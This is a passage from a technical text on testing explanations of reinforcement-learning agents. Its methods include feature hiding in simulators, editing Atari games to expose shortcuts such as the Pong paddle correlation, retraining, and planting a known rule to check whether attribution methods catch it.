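In a simulator, the analyst can hide a feature for entire episodes and measure how far the return (the total reward in an episode) falls. Engelhardt and colleagues did this with the six agents from their background-data experiment. They replaced one feature at a time with its average value, ran the agent for 100 episodes, and compared the average return with the feature's global importance. If hiding a more important feature lowers the return more, the correlation between importance and return should be strongly negative.

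| Task | Number of features | Correlation between importance and return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

In Hopper, hiding any feature badly hurt performance, whatever its SHAP importance. Nearly all the returns were close to the bottom of the range, so there was little variation for importance to predict. In Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah, the damage tended to increase with importance, but hiding a feature with low importance often did more damage than hiding one with high importance.

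Importance for actions and importance for reward can differ because the reward depends on what the actions lead to. A feature can have a large effect on the action and none on the reward, as the sign at the first junction does in the driving example. This is why SVERL has separate outcome explanations. A small change in an action can also be disastrous. Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of the episodes in which hiding an apparently unimportant feature ruined the result. In every case, the robot had fallen over or left the range of states the simulator allows. They suspect that this happens mostly in tasks like Hopper, where a fall is irreversible, and less in tasks like Swimmer, where the robot can't fall.

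Intensive care is more like Hopper in this respect, since one wrong dose can do permanent harm. So it would be risky to conclude from a measurement's low SHAP importance that a clinical agent could safely do without it.

Some methods measure importance for reward directly. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) explains robot policies by replacing one type of input during one phase of a task, then letting the robot continue from the resulting state. Its scores measure how much each input contributes to finishing the task, not its immediate effect on actions. This helps in deciding which sensors need a backup, but changing one feature and looking at the action tests the relevance claim more directly.

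The average return can mask large differences between episodes. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid the angle of the Swimmer robot's tip, the agent did very well in some episodes and very badly in others. Without the angle, it could not tell which side the tip was on, so it swam normally if it started with the right movement and otherwise came to a standstill. Testing features one at a time can also be misleading, because hiding several together often caused a complete breakdown even when hiding each one alone had seemed harmless.

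The result also depends on what replaces the hidden feature. In the treatment example, the average lactate is 0.5, a value that no patient has, so a neural network's response to it could be almost anything. If the analyst sets lactate to "high" for everyone, the agent treats all patients with low pressure. If the analyst sets it to "normal", the agent treats nobody. The agent chooses the wrong action in 25% of states with either replacement, but the first causes overtreatment and the second leaves patients in shock untreated.

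### Altering the simulator

In a simulator, researchers can also separate things that normally occur together. Atrey and colleagues did this in editable versions of two Atari games to test three claims of the kind that researchers draw from saliency maps.

The first claim was that agents playing Breakout learn to dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks and aim the ball at it. The maps did highlight the tunnel, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the strength of the highlighting changed with the tunnel's position. This undermines the maps as evidence for the claim, though it doesn't prove that the agent never aims at tunnels, because the test measured highlighting rather than actions.

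In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the alteration, so it was relying on a number that a sensible player could ignore. The highlighting stayed much the same, so it did not show how much each alteration would reduce the reward.

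The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because the saliency maps seemed to highlight enemies as they approached. In 1,000 recorded frames, distance and highlighting had no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

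### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents agents whose decisions people can read as a tree. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and made little use of the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 0.996.

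Ordinary neural agents had a similar problem, even though their saliency maps looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both kinds of agent did about as badly as random play.

Making the opponent invisible also produces a picture that the agents never saw in training, so they could have failed only because the picture was unfamiliar. A better test keeps the opponent visible but stops it moving once it has returned the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on agents trained with six algorithms. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

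| Algorithm | Original game | Opponent stops moving |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the agents went from winning to losing heavily. The IMPALA agent lost only three points, so agents don't always learn the shortcut, and each one needs its own test.

Blüml and colleagues argue that an agent's failure at an easier version of a game reveals flawed reasoning. To check that their versions were easier, they had about 130 people play both versions of 15 games, and people scored higher on the modified version in 13 of them. But a change that people handle easily can still be unfamiliar to a network. When the researchers coloured the player red in Boxing, all six agents' scores fell from between 77 and 99 to below zero, probably more because the picture was unfamiliar than because their strategy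 was mistaken.

The direction in which the agent moves can distinguish the two explanations. If the agent follows the opponent's paddle, moving that paddle up while leaving the ball alone should make the agent move up too. If the altered picture merely confuses the agent, there is no reason to expect this. The analyst can also test a change that alters the picture about as much but preserves the correlation between the positions of the paddle and the ball, such as recolouring the opponent's paddle.

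The same correlation can mislead researchers' analysis tools. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that infers a game's rules from recordings. For Pong, it inferred that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's speed, which is simpler than the true rule and nearly always right. One proposed remedy is to change the ball's speed in the game's memory and check whether the rule still holds. A surrogate classifier trained on recordings of Pong could make a similar mistake about the agent.

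### Retraining without the feature

Delfosse and colleagues also trained new agents that received no information about the opponent. These scored 17.5 in the original game, compared with 17.2 for agents that had it, and could play when the opponent was invisible.

This shows that Pong doesn't require the opponent's position, but not whether the earlier agents used it (they did). Similarly, retrained agents in Hopper could do without most of the measurements, but the original agent needed them. Retraining is therefore better for repairing an agent than for finding out what it relies on. The repair can also fail, because the new agent may recover the withheld information from other features.

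### When only historical data exist

A clinical researcher with no simulator can still change one feature in a patient's record and run the agent again on the altered record. If hiding lactate at noon changes the recommended dose, though, the researcher can't observe the effect of the new dose, because the rest of the record follows from the dose the doctor gave. Hiding a feature for a whole stay therefore produces only a list of changed recommendations. Doctors can review a sample of these, ideally without knowing which version of the agent made each recommendation.

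If the agent learned from records, the researcher can also retrain it without the feature. Some recommendations will change because training involves chance, so the researcher should retrain a few agents with all the features too and see how much their recommendations differ.

If the researcher has only the agent's recorded decisions, the remaining option is to check whether the agent treats patients with high lactate more often than patients with low lactate whose blood pressure, heart rate and other measurements are nearly the same. Close matches are scarce when there are many features, and any remaining differences could explain the result. Such comparisons are better at refuting a claim than confirming it. In Amidar, the recorded frames alone cast serious doubt on the claim about nearby enemies before anyone moved an enemy to test it.

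### A control with a planted rule

The tests so far check one finding about one agent. The analyst can also check the procedure that produced the finding by building two agents, one with a known bad rule and one without, and running the same analysis on both. Repeating this comparison shows how often the analysis distinguishes the two agents.

In the treatment example, the bad rule can be never to give the drug at night. The sound agent is the original one, and the planted agent is the same agent with this rule added. Suppose 5% of recorded states come from night shifts. The two agents then differ in 1.25% of states, those of night patients with low pressure and high lactate. With a perfect surrogate, the planted agent's global importances are 0.24 for pressure, 0.24 for lactate and 0.02 for night shift.

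Real surrogates learn from limited data. Suppose the surrogate is a decision tree that can't split off a group of fewer than five training states, a common kind of safeguard against fitting noise. It can learn the night rule only if at least five training states show it. With fewer, night shift gets an importance of zero for both agents. The chance of having at least five is 11% with 200 training states, 56% with 400 and 99.5% with 1,000.

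The table compares several ways of judging the agents. The last column gives the chance that an agent which passes the check is free of the rule, assuming the chance was 50% before the check.

| Check | Planted agents caught | Sound agents wrongly flagged | Chance that an agent that passes is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the top two features sensible? | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Does night shift have any importance? (200 training states) | 11% | 0% | 53% |
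| The same with 400 training states | 56% | 0% | 69% |
| The same with 1,000 training states | 99.5% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Does switching day and night change the agent's action in any of 20 recorded states? | 99.7% | 0% | 99.7% |

Checking whether the top features make sense can't distinguish the two agents, because pressure and lactate come first for both. The direct test needs only 20 states because it creates night patients by switching the night-shift feature, and it fails only if none of the 20 has both warning signs. The analyst doesn't have to suspect night shift beforehand, since switching each of the three features in turn across the 20 states takes only 60 extra runs of the agent.

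The zeros in the third column depend on the features being independent. If sicker patients tended to arrive at night, a check based on conditional SHAP would flag both agents and so fail to distinguish them.

With a real agent, the analyst must also confirm that the agent learned the planted rule. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on X-rays after adding a hospital tag to every image in one category. They counted a classifier as relying on the tag if adding it to other images changed the answer to that category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. A model may ignore a planted feature when the original features already predict well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) deals with this by reassigning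 labels so that the original features become less useful.

Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods highlighted the tag in classifiers that relied on it, but also to some extent in classifiers that ignored it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had also found that some methods produced such false positives more often than others. Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to use explanations to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts did not reliably reject the defective classifiers with any of the three types of explanation tested. Among those who had been warned, only users of a method that tests for named concepts did so. None of the methods was SHAP and all the data were images, but the result is a good reason to hide from the judges both which agent has the planted rule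 and what the rule is.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It uses a measure from information theory and finds that explanations contain significant information about shortcuts that nobody knew to look for. Both results can be right, because a statistical method may detect differences that people miss.

A control can also use agents with different goals, as *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to die as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. With maps of the most influential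 parts of the screen, people were right 22.5% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. With videos of what the agent had done in a similar situation, they were right 53% of the time. People were often overconfident, and their accuracy did not correlate with how well they felt they understood an explanation.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a stricter test. A language-model coding agent will receive a malfunctioning reinforcement-learning agent and an explanation method, which it can use repeatedly to test its guesses about the fault. The method's score will depend on how much it helps the coding agent find and repair the fault.
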